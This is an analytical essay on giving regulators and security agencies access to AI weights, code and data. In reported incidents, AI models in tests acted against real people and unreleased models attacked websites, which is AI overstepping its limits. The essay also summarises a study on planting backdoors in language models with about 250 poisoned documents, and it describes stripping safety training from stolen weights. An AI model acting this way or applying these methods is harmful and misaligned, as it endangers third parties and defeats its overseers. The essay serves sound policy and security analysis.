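Suppose a state has a 60% chance of stealing a model's weights from the developer and the same chance of stealing them from the regulator. The regulator's copy raises the chance of theft from 60% to 84%. Poor security at the developer reduces the risk that the regulator's copy adds, but not to zero. Suppose instead that a criminal gang has a 1% chance against a developer at security level 3 and a 10% chance against a regulator at level 2. The chance of theft rises from 1% to almost 11%, so nearly all the risk comes from the regulator. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a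 regulator should not hold weights at a lower security level than the developer's, and that it would have to improve its security whenever the developer did.

### Code and know-how

The 2024 RAND report covers only the theft of weights, so it offers little support for BSA's position on source code. The 2026 report is more relevant because it covers algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A thief who learns a technique can use it in every later model. However, only an organisation with enough chips, data and engineers can do so directly, so a gang would have to sell it.

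Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and some of it fits into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. This includes bribery, planted employees and staff who say too much at a conference. The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each person sees only what their work requires. At the highest level, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

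An inspector with the combined access of every employee would undo that division. This is a better objection than BSA's, which is that the draft doesn't link access to the purpose of an evaluation. The Commission could assign different inspectors to different compartments, but they might then miss a fault that arises from how the parts work together.

### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements already restrict what regulators can see. Governments that sign them promise not to require foreign companies to hand over or give access to their software's source code as a condition of selling or using the software. Such clauses appear in Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, as well as in the EU–UK trade agreement and the CPTPP, a mainly Pacific trade pact that the UK has joined. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI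 Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, a University of Oxford policy brief, that governments introduced the clauses to stop other countries from demanding companies' technology in return for market access.

Each agreement makes different exceptions. The CPTPP's exception lets a government order changes to source code so that it complies with the law, but not demand access to it. The USMCA lets selected public bodies see code case by case, which critics say leaves no room for routine checks before a product goes on sale. The UK's agreement with Ukraine allows wider access. Regulators, courts and "designated conformity assessment bodies" (which check whether products meet legal standards) can demand code for an inspection or investigation, and governments must prevent unauthorised disclosure.

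Jones and colleagues think even the newer exceptions are too narrow. The UK–Ukraine agreement doesn't define "designated conformity assessment body", so a government that wanted private auditors to inspect AI systems couldn't be sure they qualified. The agreements also don't define "source code of software". A broad reading could include training data, and even a fairly narrow one could include APIs, which inspectors need for many black-box tests. The agreements typically exclude government procurement, which partially exempts state systems. A customs service could therefore require a foreign supplier to show it the code of a cargo model, but the exemption might not cover a component the supplier had bought from someone else.

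The brief also questions whether the clauses protect anyone. The governments known for forcing companies to disclose code have not signed treaties that contain them, and a company normally can't invoke the clause itself. Yet the clauses have affected regulation, as when the EU narrowed its plans for the AI Act to fit its trade commitments. The United States withdrew its support for such clauses in October 2023, saying it needed room to regulate, and New Zealand has stopped negotiating them. Jones and colleagues would prefer to drop the clauses and rely on trade-secret law, with an explicit exemption for regulators.

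The clauses are poorly designed as protection against espionage. They cover trivial as well as valuable code, and they bar access as well as transfer. Unless an exception applies, a government can't require a company to let an inspector read its code, even in the company's own office, under guard and without taking notes.

### Security or commercial secrecy

Companies also have reasons unrelated to spies for keeping inspectors out. Jones and colleagues note that developers worry about their trade secrets and the damage a bad assessment would do to their reputation. A company with either worry could present it as a security need, and a regulator might struggle to tell the difference. BSA says openly that it wants the Commission to give up mandatory access to source code because proprietary information could reach competitors and because it sees no added value in such access.

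Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that the AI Act makes trade secrecy too easy to claim. An authority may request only what is strictly necessary, while a company can assert confidentiality with little evidence, so the authority may have to litigate before it sees anything. Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify a claim. If they failed, the authority would examine the material in a secure setting. He cites a 2025 judgment about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a trade secret does not automatically defeat a request for information, and that an authority or court must decide what the company can withhold. That case concerned an individual's rights under data protection law, so it supports inspection of AI models only by analogy.

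Defenders of the industry's position can reply that a self-interested argument may still be correct. RAND, which does not sell AI models, also thinks that states and criminals want the weights. Commercial and security motives overlap, because foreign states would often steal the same training methods that competitors would pay for.

One way to tell whether a company fears theft or embarrassment is to ask if it would accept the same inspection on its own premises. Inspectors would choose the tests, see the same code or internals, work on the company's machines and leave with their findings but no copy of the system. This would remove most of the added risk of theft without making an embarrassing finding less likely. A company that mainly fears theft should prefer this to handing over a copy. If it still refuses, it should have to give the regulator another reason.

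BSA comes close to passing this test on weights. It accepts on-premises testing and secure environments, though it doesn't say whether inspectors could see the model's internals there. It fails on source code because it wants the Commission to delete the power and offers no supervised alternative. CCIA Europe would allow deeper access as a last resort, so its dispute with the Commission is more about when inspectors may look and how they protect what they see.

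The test is less reliable for know-how, since an inspector can memorise a training technique. A company might welcome on-site tests of its model and still have a security reason to keep inspectors away from its training code. It then helps to ask who else has access. BSA itself says that developers routinely offer models through other companies' cloud platforms. A developer that trusts several cloud companies with its weights would need to explain why no regulator could meet the same conditions. If the developer has already published the weights, it has no security reason to withhold them from a regulator, and RAND sees no value in protecting individual copies of such models.

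A company could also agree to an on-site inspection but limit inspectors to two days, one desk and a list of permitted questions. The regulator should therefore apply the test to the terms the company offers, including how long inspectors may stay and whether they can run tests that the company didn't choose.

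## The case for leaving inspection to security agencies

An inspector who works on a company's machines and leaves without a copy can still memorise a training technique, take a bribe or turn out to be a spy. People who worry most about this care more about who inspects than where, and think only bodies with cleared staff, classified networks and counterintelligence (finding and stopping foreign spies) should look inside the most dangerous AI systems. A civil regulator would have to rely on what those bodies told it.

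### Why agencies might be safer

Many of the premises come from Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has also written about the harms of excessive government secrecy. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* argues that leading AI labs resemble private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs more than ordinary companies, and that they cannot defend themselves alone against a determined state. It cites a report by Gladstone AI, which describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. The report also describes a way to work out a small model's architecture from the power its hardware uses.

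Arnold would require only minimal disclosure for low-risk models. Intermediate-risk models would undergo safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for their weights and new algorithms. For the riskiest models, he wants government-audited data centres and a classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Staff would need federal vetting, a clearance and continuous security training.

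Arnold writes about how to protect labs and doesn't say who should inspect them. But if a model's weights were a state secret, as he proposes, nobody could examine them without a clearance, which would rule out most outside experts and nearly all foreign ones.

An intelligence service that intercepts a rival's messages may learn that the rival is recruiting someone on the inspection team, while a civil regulator might find out only after secrets have been stolen. Foreign spies already target security agencies, so holding one more secret might attract few new attackers, but it could quickly make an obscure regulator a target. Agencies also know how foreign hackers work, which helps them design realistic tests. If they keep those tests secret, developers can't train models to pass them.

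Suppose a foreign state has a 20% chance of stealing a model's weights from the developer, a 30% chance of stealing a copy from a civil regulator and a 5% chance of stealing one from a security agency. These figures are invented. If the chances are independent, giving the regulator a copy raises the overall chance of theft from 20% to 44%, while giving the agency one raises it only to 24%. Security agencies lose secrets too. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service.

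The comparison with nuclear facilities supports using civilian inspectors with security clearances better than it supports using inspectors from security agencies. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian regulator whose staff hold security clearances, inspects private nuclear plants. A government could clear an AI regulator's inspectors in the same way, give them a classified network and ask its counterintelligence service to watch over them. Defenders of the agencies can reply that a civil regulator would take years to build all this, while the agencies already have it.

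### European access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software. Defenders can use it to fix flaws in their own systems, and attackers could use it to break into other people's. Anthropic gave selected partners early access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

EU bodies sought access from April, and the European Commission gave no specifics when asked how it would secure that access. Supporters of agency inspection can fairly argue that an institution should explain how it will guard a dangerous model before it gets one. But the Commission's lack of detail is weak evidence of poor security, because organisations often avoid describing their defences in public, and a security agency would probably have said even less.

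By September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5. ENISA is a civilian body that helps governments and companies prepare for cyberattacks, and it neither runs spies nor has the power to order Anthropic to change a model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that AI companies are reluctant to give the Commission's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Their reluctance is therefore about business as well as security, since a tester that can't regulate them is less of a commercial threat.

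ENISA's access shows that a civilian body outside the United States could get to test such a model, but not that the access was safe, because a theft can take years to discover. The risk also depends on what ENISA could see. Testers who only send queries can learn what a model does but can't lose its weights.

### The American testing framework

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave security agencies a leading role in examining advanced models. The order requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.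 This access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk.

One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. But the order doesn't specify whether "access" means queries, fine-tuning or the weights, so its effect on the risk of theft is hard to judge.

Thirty days is about 21 working days, barely more than the minimum that Charnock and colleagues set for their most basic level of access. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. The Brennan Center also asks what would happen if the agencies and the developer still disagreed when the time ran out.

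On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to RUSI, officials cited technologies "essential to the national security of the United States" and disagreed with the company about a flaw that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it could not easily comply any other way. The government allowed access again only after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

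On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, although the order disclaims any mandatory licence. The Next Web cites a CNBC report that the labs now needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that participation was voluntary. That may be formally true, but a company has a strong reason to take part when the government has just shut down a competitor's product.

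The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials had classified the benchmarks and thresholds, but not the framework itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Other companies knew less, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that firms outside the briefings might not volunteer for a process they don't understand.

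An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy around the US government's AI evaluation framework "baffling", and Fortune (2026) could not establish whether national security was the reason for it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government quickly released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found almost everything of substance blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November the government refused to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

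The argument for agency inspection justifies some of this secrecy. A model's weights and a description of its unfixed flaws would help an attacker. The test questions should also stay secret, because a developer could train a model on them. A foreign service might even learn from the threshold what the NSA considers dangerous. But the rules on who must be tested, who decides and how a company can object would help a spy very little. Officials classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security, and they did not classify the framework. Unclassified documents can still contain sensitive details, but officials could remove those and publish the rest.

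The framework also leaves out some of the models that matter most for security. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review covers only closed models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, counterintelligence has nothing left to protect, which removes one argument for agency inspection. But the argument for testing the model before release is stronger, because nobody can recall the weights after attackers have downloaded them.

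### The UK institute loses early access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, had tested leading American models before their release under voluntary arrangements. In September 2026 Anthropic left it out of the tests of a new model, Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time the company had excluded AISI from pre-release tests. In July, AISI had found that models in its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the tests (AISI, 2026), and it has since tightened its safeguards. However, *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that Anthropic neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to the July findings.

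On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official's reason was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said that Washington had treated every new frontier model this way and that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report, and both companies declined to comment.

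This reason has some force. Suppose a new model can find 500 unknown flaws in software that American hospitals and power companies use, and fixing most of them takes three weeks. Each organisation that gets the model during those weeks gives someone another opportunity to use it to find and exploit the flaws. But British hospitals run the same software, and their defenders would also want three weeks' notice. The reason also supports only a short delay, because the danger falls as defenders fix the flaws.

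The official's reason also differs from the one in the argument for agency inspection. The official, as quoted, didn't claim that AISI might leak a model's weights or that its staff were untrustworthy. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and AISI already does national security work, so by the usual standards of clearances and secure networks it should be among the safest foreign testers. If Washington's policy excludes even AISI, that policy depends more on nationality and timing than on the inspector's security.

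On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. American developers could again give the British government early access, according to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The account gave no reason for the change, and the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

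It is also unclear whether Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of the request or had already decided to. Two days after the Telegraph's report, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still described it as unresolved whether the unpublished framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The reversal shows that Washington could be persuaded, or could change its own mind. But AISI can't plan a testing programme around a rule it has not read and that officials can change within three weeks.

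### When the inspectors work in secret

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former legal adviser at the US National Security Council, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that intelligence and defence agencies already work inside one black box, because the public cannot see what they do. Many AI systems are a second, because even their users can't fully explain why a system produced a given answer. When the agencies use these systems, the people who are supposed to check the agencies lose much of their ability to do so.

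Suppose an intelligence officer puts someone on a watch list. A judge or legislator with the right access can ask the officer for the reasons and test them against the evidence. If a model made the recommendation, the officer may know only the person's score, such as 0.93. The overseer has to ask how accurate the model is, what data it learned from and whether it works for similar people. The officer may not know, and the outside researchers who could find out don't have access.

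Deeks writes about agencies that use AI, but her argument also applies to inspecting commercial models because the same agencies do both. The Trump administration told them in June to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency that wants to use a model has a reason to approve it quickly. The NSA also has a reason to keep some software flaws secret, since it can use them to spy. The executive order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute fixes, but the NSA helps run the clearinghouse.

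The agencies may also look for too few kinds of fault. Their task under the order is to measure a model's cyber capabilities. An agency that tests only for hacking won't discover that a model discriminates or that its developer misreported its own safety tests. For such faults, *d*, the added chance that inspectors find and correct a fault, is close to zero, however good the agency's security is.

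The timing of the tests leaves another gap. Writing for the Brennan Center, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, apply this to the summer's cyberattacks, in which unreleased models attacked Hugging Face and government websites during companies' experiments. The American framework provides access in the period before a planned release, which may never come if a company uses a model only internally. A security agency could solve this by inspecting earlier, but so could any regulator with the power to do so.

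RUSI accepts that security officials should pay some attention to advanced AI, but expects problems if they alone decide questions of access. It warns of fragmentation, because each company and government sets its own terms and there is no agreement on how much access a tester needs. It contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out the AI Office's powers to demand information and evaluate models.

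RUSI also warns against excluding allies from American models. After the June cut-off, allied governments knew they could lose access to an American model overnight, which gives them a reason to build their own or rely on open ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from China's Alibaba. If more countries do the same, American agencies will inspect a smaller share of the models in use.

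RUSI considers capture the more serious risk, meaning that governments could shape what companies offer. Without a shared standard, each company negotiates with Washington alone. Anthropic had little leverage to refuse an inspection, because the Pentagon had already labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company on good terms with the government can also gain, because being a trusted partner helps it win contracts. The Center for American Progress gives a cruder hypothetical, in which an administration secretly lets one political party use a new model before an election and keeps it from the other.

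There are also doubts about whether the agencies can do the job. The Brennan Center notes that the administration had cut a third of the staff at CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency that shares responsibility for the tests, and had purged the NSA's leadership. The Treasury, which also has a leading role, knows about threats to banks but has little wider expertise in AI. The Commerce Department's own AI testing centre could continue its evaluations, but Gizmodo reported doubts about whether it could still publish its findings. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target.

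### Legislators, inspectors general and courts

Defenders of the agencies can answer that secret work can still be supervised. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can question officials in closed sessions, with help from cleared staff. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American departments and agencies, can demand documents and interview employees. Judges can examine classified evidence in private. Supporters argue that overseers who can supervise spying can also supervise the testing of AI models.

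The events of 2026 give this reply mixed support. Several senators had to write to the administration for basic information about the framework. Inspectors general are also easier to remove than the reply implies. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them in a single night, including the one for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

Courts have been a better check on some government actions than on others. A federal judge concluded that the "supply chain risk" label was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. Just Security, an online journal on national security law, predicts that courts would quickly block a compulsory licence with no basis in statute. But courts can rule only on cases brought to them, so when a company quietly accepts a "voluntary" delay, judges have nothing to decide. Protect Democracy did sue, but it had received mostly blank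 pages by the time the government refused to release more.

Even determined overseers might miss a bad test. Suppose the NSA reports that a model scored 62 on a classified benchmark and that the threshold is 70. A senator can confirm that the agency followed its procedure, but not that the benchmark measures anything useful. Checking the benchmark would take a technical expert who could repeat some of the tests. Deeks suggests that Congress could regulate the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, with approval at the top of government and notice to Congress. This would make somebody responsible for each decision but would not by itself supply the technical expertise.

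A second group of inspectors could check an agency's work by repeating a sample of its tests. Cleared staff from a civil regulator could do this without removing anything, perhaps working on site as inspectors do when they read police files. An allied government's testers could do the same. Deeks counts allies among the less conventional checks on American agencies, and the White House's request to withhold models from AISI temporarily removed one such check.

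### Military and national security systems in the EU

European law already leaves the inspection of some AI systems to the state's own security bodies and their overseers. Under Article 2(3), the AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The Act's preamble justifies this mainly on the grounds that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and that international law is a better framework for rules on lethal force.

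Much depends on the word "exclusively", because many systems have more than one use.

| System and use | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An army uses a system built only to identify military targets | No |
| An intelligence service adapts a commercial system for national security work | Not to that use |
| A supplier sells the same system to an army and to the police | Yes, and the supplier must comply |
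| Police adopt a system that a company built for the army | Yes, for the police's use |
| Customs uses a model to find drugs in cargo | Yes, although many duties apply only to uses that the Act treats as high-risk |

The exclusion concerns AI systems, so the AI Office can still examine a general-purpose model on the European market even if an army also builds on it. The Office would not be able to examine the army's own version, which has its own data and instructions.

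A government might describe an ordinary police or border system as a matter of national security. In *Privacy International* (2020), a case about telephone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that governments cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security when they impose duties on private companies. The Court might read Article 2(3) of the AI Act differently, because the Act excludes national security uses regardless of who carries them out.

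Where the Act doesn't apply, oversight depends on national law. In the Netherlands, a review committee independent of the intelligence services can inspect their computer systems directly. Elsewhere, a parliamentary committee may have to rely on what the services choose to show it. People can also complain to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2021 that Britain's former system for intercepting communications in bulk lacked adequate safeguards, including independent authorisation. But someone who doesn't know that an AI system flagged them is unlikely to bring a case.

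Weapons have a separate check under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states that have joined it to review whether a new weapon would break international law. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The Council of Europe's convention on AI adds little, because it doesn't cover national defence and doesn't oblige governments to apply it to national security work.

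These overseers may have the clearances to see everything, but few of them employ people who can test a model. Civil regulators are more likely to have such people but can't demand entry. They can still ask whether an agency uses the system for anything besides national security, because the AI Act applies to those other uses.

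## How much inspected material would help an attacker

Cleared staff and classified networks are worth their cost only if the material they guard would help whoever stole it. In the inequality *d* × *F* > *p* × *L*, *L* is the harm that follows when an attacker gets an item. Cryptographers have argued since the nineteenth century about how much it matters if an enemy learns how a system works, and both sides of the dispute over regulators' access can use their answer.

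### Ciphers that survive disclosure

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must not need to be secret, so that it causes no trouble if the enemy steals it. Another is that its users must be able to change the key at will. The key is a short secret, such as a word or number, that sets how the cipher scrambles a particular message. If the enemy captures a cipher machine, the army can change the key and keep using the same cipher.

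In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, also assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He thought the assumption safe because it was pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because the enemy would find out eventually. He also pointed out that if the enemy doesn't know which kind of cipher a sender used, one can treat the kind as part of the key, which makes it possible to calculate how much hiding the design helps. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. If the sender might have used any of three kinds of cipher, each with that many keys, hiding the kind only triples the number of possibilities. But if a system has only one possible key, anyone who knows the system can read the message.

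*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies this history to AI developers and argues that hiding a design is weak protection, because the flaws are still there and an attacker may find them anyway. Owners who rely on secrecy can also feel safer than they are. When outsiders can study a design, they find flaws, push the designers to fix them and teach other designers what to avoid. The paper also cites a caution from the security writer Bruce Schneier that openness helps only if people actually study the code and developers fix what they find.

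They also concede that secrecy can add some protection. If a designer uses every good defence and then keeps the design private, attackers may have a harder time because they must first work out how the system works. The principles that Hall and colleagues defend are a way of deciding what to disclose and to whom, and don't require anyone to publish every detail. Governments often keep the designs of their own ciphers secret, even though those designs may be strong enough to stay secure if disclosed.

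So Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't show that giving material to a regulator is harmless. But if an owner rightly objects that a leak of the source code would bring a system down, the system already depends on no employee, supplier or hacker ever revealing that code. The owner then has a real reason to worry about inspectors, and also a fault to fix whether or not they come.

### A model as both lock and valuables

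Kerckhoffs wrote about how to keep an enemy from reading a message. A frontier model's weights are partly like the message, because they are the valuable thing that the developer is protecting. They are also partly like the cipher, because they store the training that makes the model refuse to help with a weapon. A thief who has the weights has the model itself, and can fine-tune it in private until most of its safety training is gone.

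A developer can't recall a copied model, whereas an army can change a captured key in minutes. Weaknesses in a model are also harder to fix than most software flaws. A developer might be able to filter out a particular dangerous prompt within a day, but removing the underlying tendency may take retraining and retesting. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that, for this reason, AI is more like biosecurity than computer security. Biologists are more cautious than computer security researchers about publishing weaknesses because nobody can patch the human body.

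The principle fits the systems around the model much better. A developer can design its source code, data store and approval procedures assuming that a thief has read all about them. The remaining secrets would be small and easy to replace, such as passwords, encryption keys and the questions in the next safety test. A developer that did this could show an inspector most of these systems at little risk.

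### What each kind of material adds

*L* should count only the extra harm that the material lets an attacker do. The amount depends on whether the attacker wants to steal, evade or sabotage the system.

**Weights** help most with theft, since they are the product. They also help people get round a model's safeguards, mainly because whoever holds them can experiment unobserved. In the earlier example of a rare dangerous answer, someone would need about 300,000 random prompts to be fairly sure of seeing it. If the developer allowed each account 1,000 prompts a day, a single account would need 300 days, and the developer could close it at any point. A thief with the weights and enough computing power could run all the prompts unseen, and could use the model's gradients to search more efficiently.

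Having a closed model's weights gives an attacker less of an advantage when attacks developed on open models also work on the closed one, since those attacks don't require its weights. The weights alone are also of limited use for sabotage, because altering a stolen copy doesn't change the model that customers use.

A draft chapter on AI security by drsezzer suggests that thieves are more likely to take a model than its training data, because the model is smaller and easier to smuggle out. That is plausible for large language models, though the chapter includes no count of thefts. Size protects neither a customs model nor its training data. The model might take up only a few megabytes, so under a limit on outgoing data that would make copying out a frontier model's weights take decades, copying out the customs model would take a day.

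**Source code** can contain the training methods that a rival would most like to copy and, in a detection system, the thresholds that a smuggler needs to stay below. A hacker planning sabotage could search it for security flaws, much as Contag and colleagues searched engine software for cheats. Models such as Mythos have made that search easier, both for hackers and for owners, who can fix the flaws they find before an inspector arrives.

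Training data is a bigger problem in AI than in most computer security. Hall and colleagues explain that security specialists can usually separate a system's design from the private data that passes through it, whereas a model's behaviour depends on the data it learned from. An inspector who wants to know why a model is biased may therefore have to see records about real people. Withholding the data while sharing the model doesn't fully protect those records, because people can sometimes recover training data from the weights, or even from the model's answers.

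Removing names from the data is not a reliable fix either. Netflix and AOL released user data they believed was anonymous, and outsiders then identified some of the people in it. Customs records would be at least as revealing. If only one firm in a country imports a certain machine part, anybody in the trade can recognise its declarations without a name on them. For a foreign intelligence service, these records might be worth more than the model. The damage from a leak would also be permanent, because a firm can't change its past suppliers.

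**Documentation** usually helps an attacker least. A description of a model's purpose, inputs and limits may show a thief what is worth taking, but it doesn't supply a working system. Security documents are an exception. A regulator checking how well a company guards its weights may ask where they are stored, which staff can reach them and which weaknesses the company's own testers found. The answers could be more useful than the source code to someone planning to steal the weights. An inspector can often read them on site and take away only a conclusion.

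**Lists of known faults** lose their value faster than any other inspected material. They can save an attacker months of searching for a way round a model's safeguards, though they are no use for copying the model. An entry is worth little once the owner has fixed the fault, so the risk depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose a regulator has a 1% chance of losing such a list in any month. The chance of a useful leak is about 0.5% if the owner needs two weeks to fix everything, and almost 6% if the repair takes six months of retraining.

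Computer security already handles this through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair and then tells the public. A regulator could see the list during the private stage. Waiting until the repair was finished would cut the risk further, but the regulator could then no longer make a slow company hurry. Hall and colleagues note that AI makes it harder to decide whom to warn. If a model can repeat private data from its training, the people affected include the model's developer, the data's owner and the people the data describes.

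A combined list of faults from several companies needs more careful handling than separate lists, since an attack on one model may work on another. Combining the lists lets a regulator see when a fault is common across the industry, but it could record that finding without keeping the prompts that trigger the fault.

### Reading data and altering it

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many harmful documents an attacker would have to slip into a language model's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model sees a certain phrase. The researchers came mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Their experiment might seem to be a reason to keep training data away from regulators.

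Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

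Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly 600 times fewer. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

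Anthropic says it is unclear whether the experiment's result holds for larger models, or for more harmful behaviour such as writing insecure code. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Even so, the experiment makes poisoning look more practical than it did before.

The study is weak evidence about the danger of letting inspectors read training data, because its attacker can change what the model learns from. A spy who steals a regulator's read-only copy can't do that. Adding 250 documents or many more to the stolen copy wouldn't affect the company's model. Anthropic makes the related point that attackers' main difficulty is getting data they control into the training set, not producing enough of it. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, so an attacker can attempt this without going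 through a regulator. Reading the data might help an attacker a little, by showing which websites the developer uses and what its filters let through.

Regulators become a possible route for poisoning when they send data back to the company. An inspector might find biased labels and send a corrected file, or supply test cases that the company later uses for training. The company should treat this data as it would data from any outsider, and compare any corrected file with its own copy. Inspectors who work on the company's machines should be able to read the training data but not change it. A more direct danger for a customs model is a bribed officer who records a container of cocaine as clean, because the next version of the model will learn from that record.

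Poisoning also gives inspectors a reason to ask for training data. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. Reading a sample of the data wouldn't help much. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model would have been trained on about 155 million documents, and an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones. The inspector would have to run search programs over the whole set, which is easiest to do where the data is already stored.

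### Systems that detect fraud and smuggling

Kerckhoffs's principle is hardest to apply to systems that pick people or cargo for investigation. Hall and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Publishing what a model measures can make the model less useful, and they know of no good parallel to this in computer security. A fraud model may work less well once fraudsters have read its design, while a strong cipher is unaffected.

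A Dutch court considered such a system in 2020. SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, linked government files to find people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. The government had been cross-referencing files since 2014 to look for "unlikely citizen profiles", according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020). The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data. Each warning sign carried points, with rarer signs carrying more, and people whose total passed a cut-off became potential hits for analysts to check.

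The Dutch State refused to reveal SyRI's risk indicators or risk model, even to the judges, because citizens could then adjust their behaviour. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The Hague District Court (2020) said it could not check that description.

The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify such a system, but ruled that the SyRI legislation broke Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the system made links based on bias, for example against poorer people or immigrants. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the State had dealt with that risk. The law didn't require an independent body to review a whole project in advance, and the group that advised the minister was made up of representatives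 of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The data protection authority had only a general power to monitor afterwards.

The Hague District Court objected to the State keeping its risk models secret without compensating legal safeguards. It did not say that the State must publish them, and it refused to order the State to give them to the campaigners who had sued. This fits well with confidential inspection, in which a regulator sees the model and suspects don't. But the judges did not rule that inspection alone would have made SyRI lawful, since they also objected to how much data the system could use. Nor did they need to decide how far people would have changed their behaviour if the models had been public.

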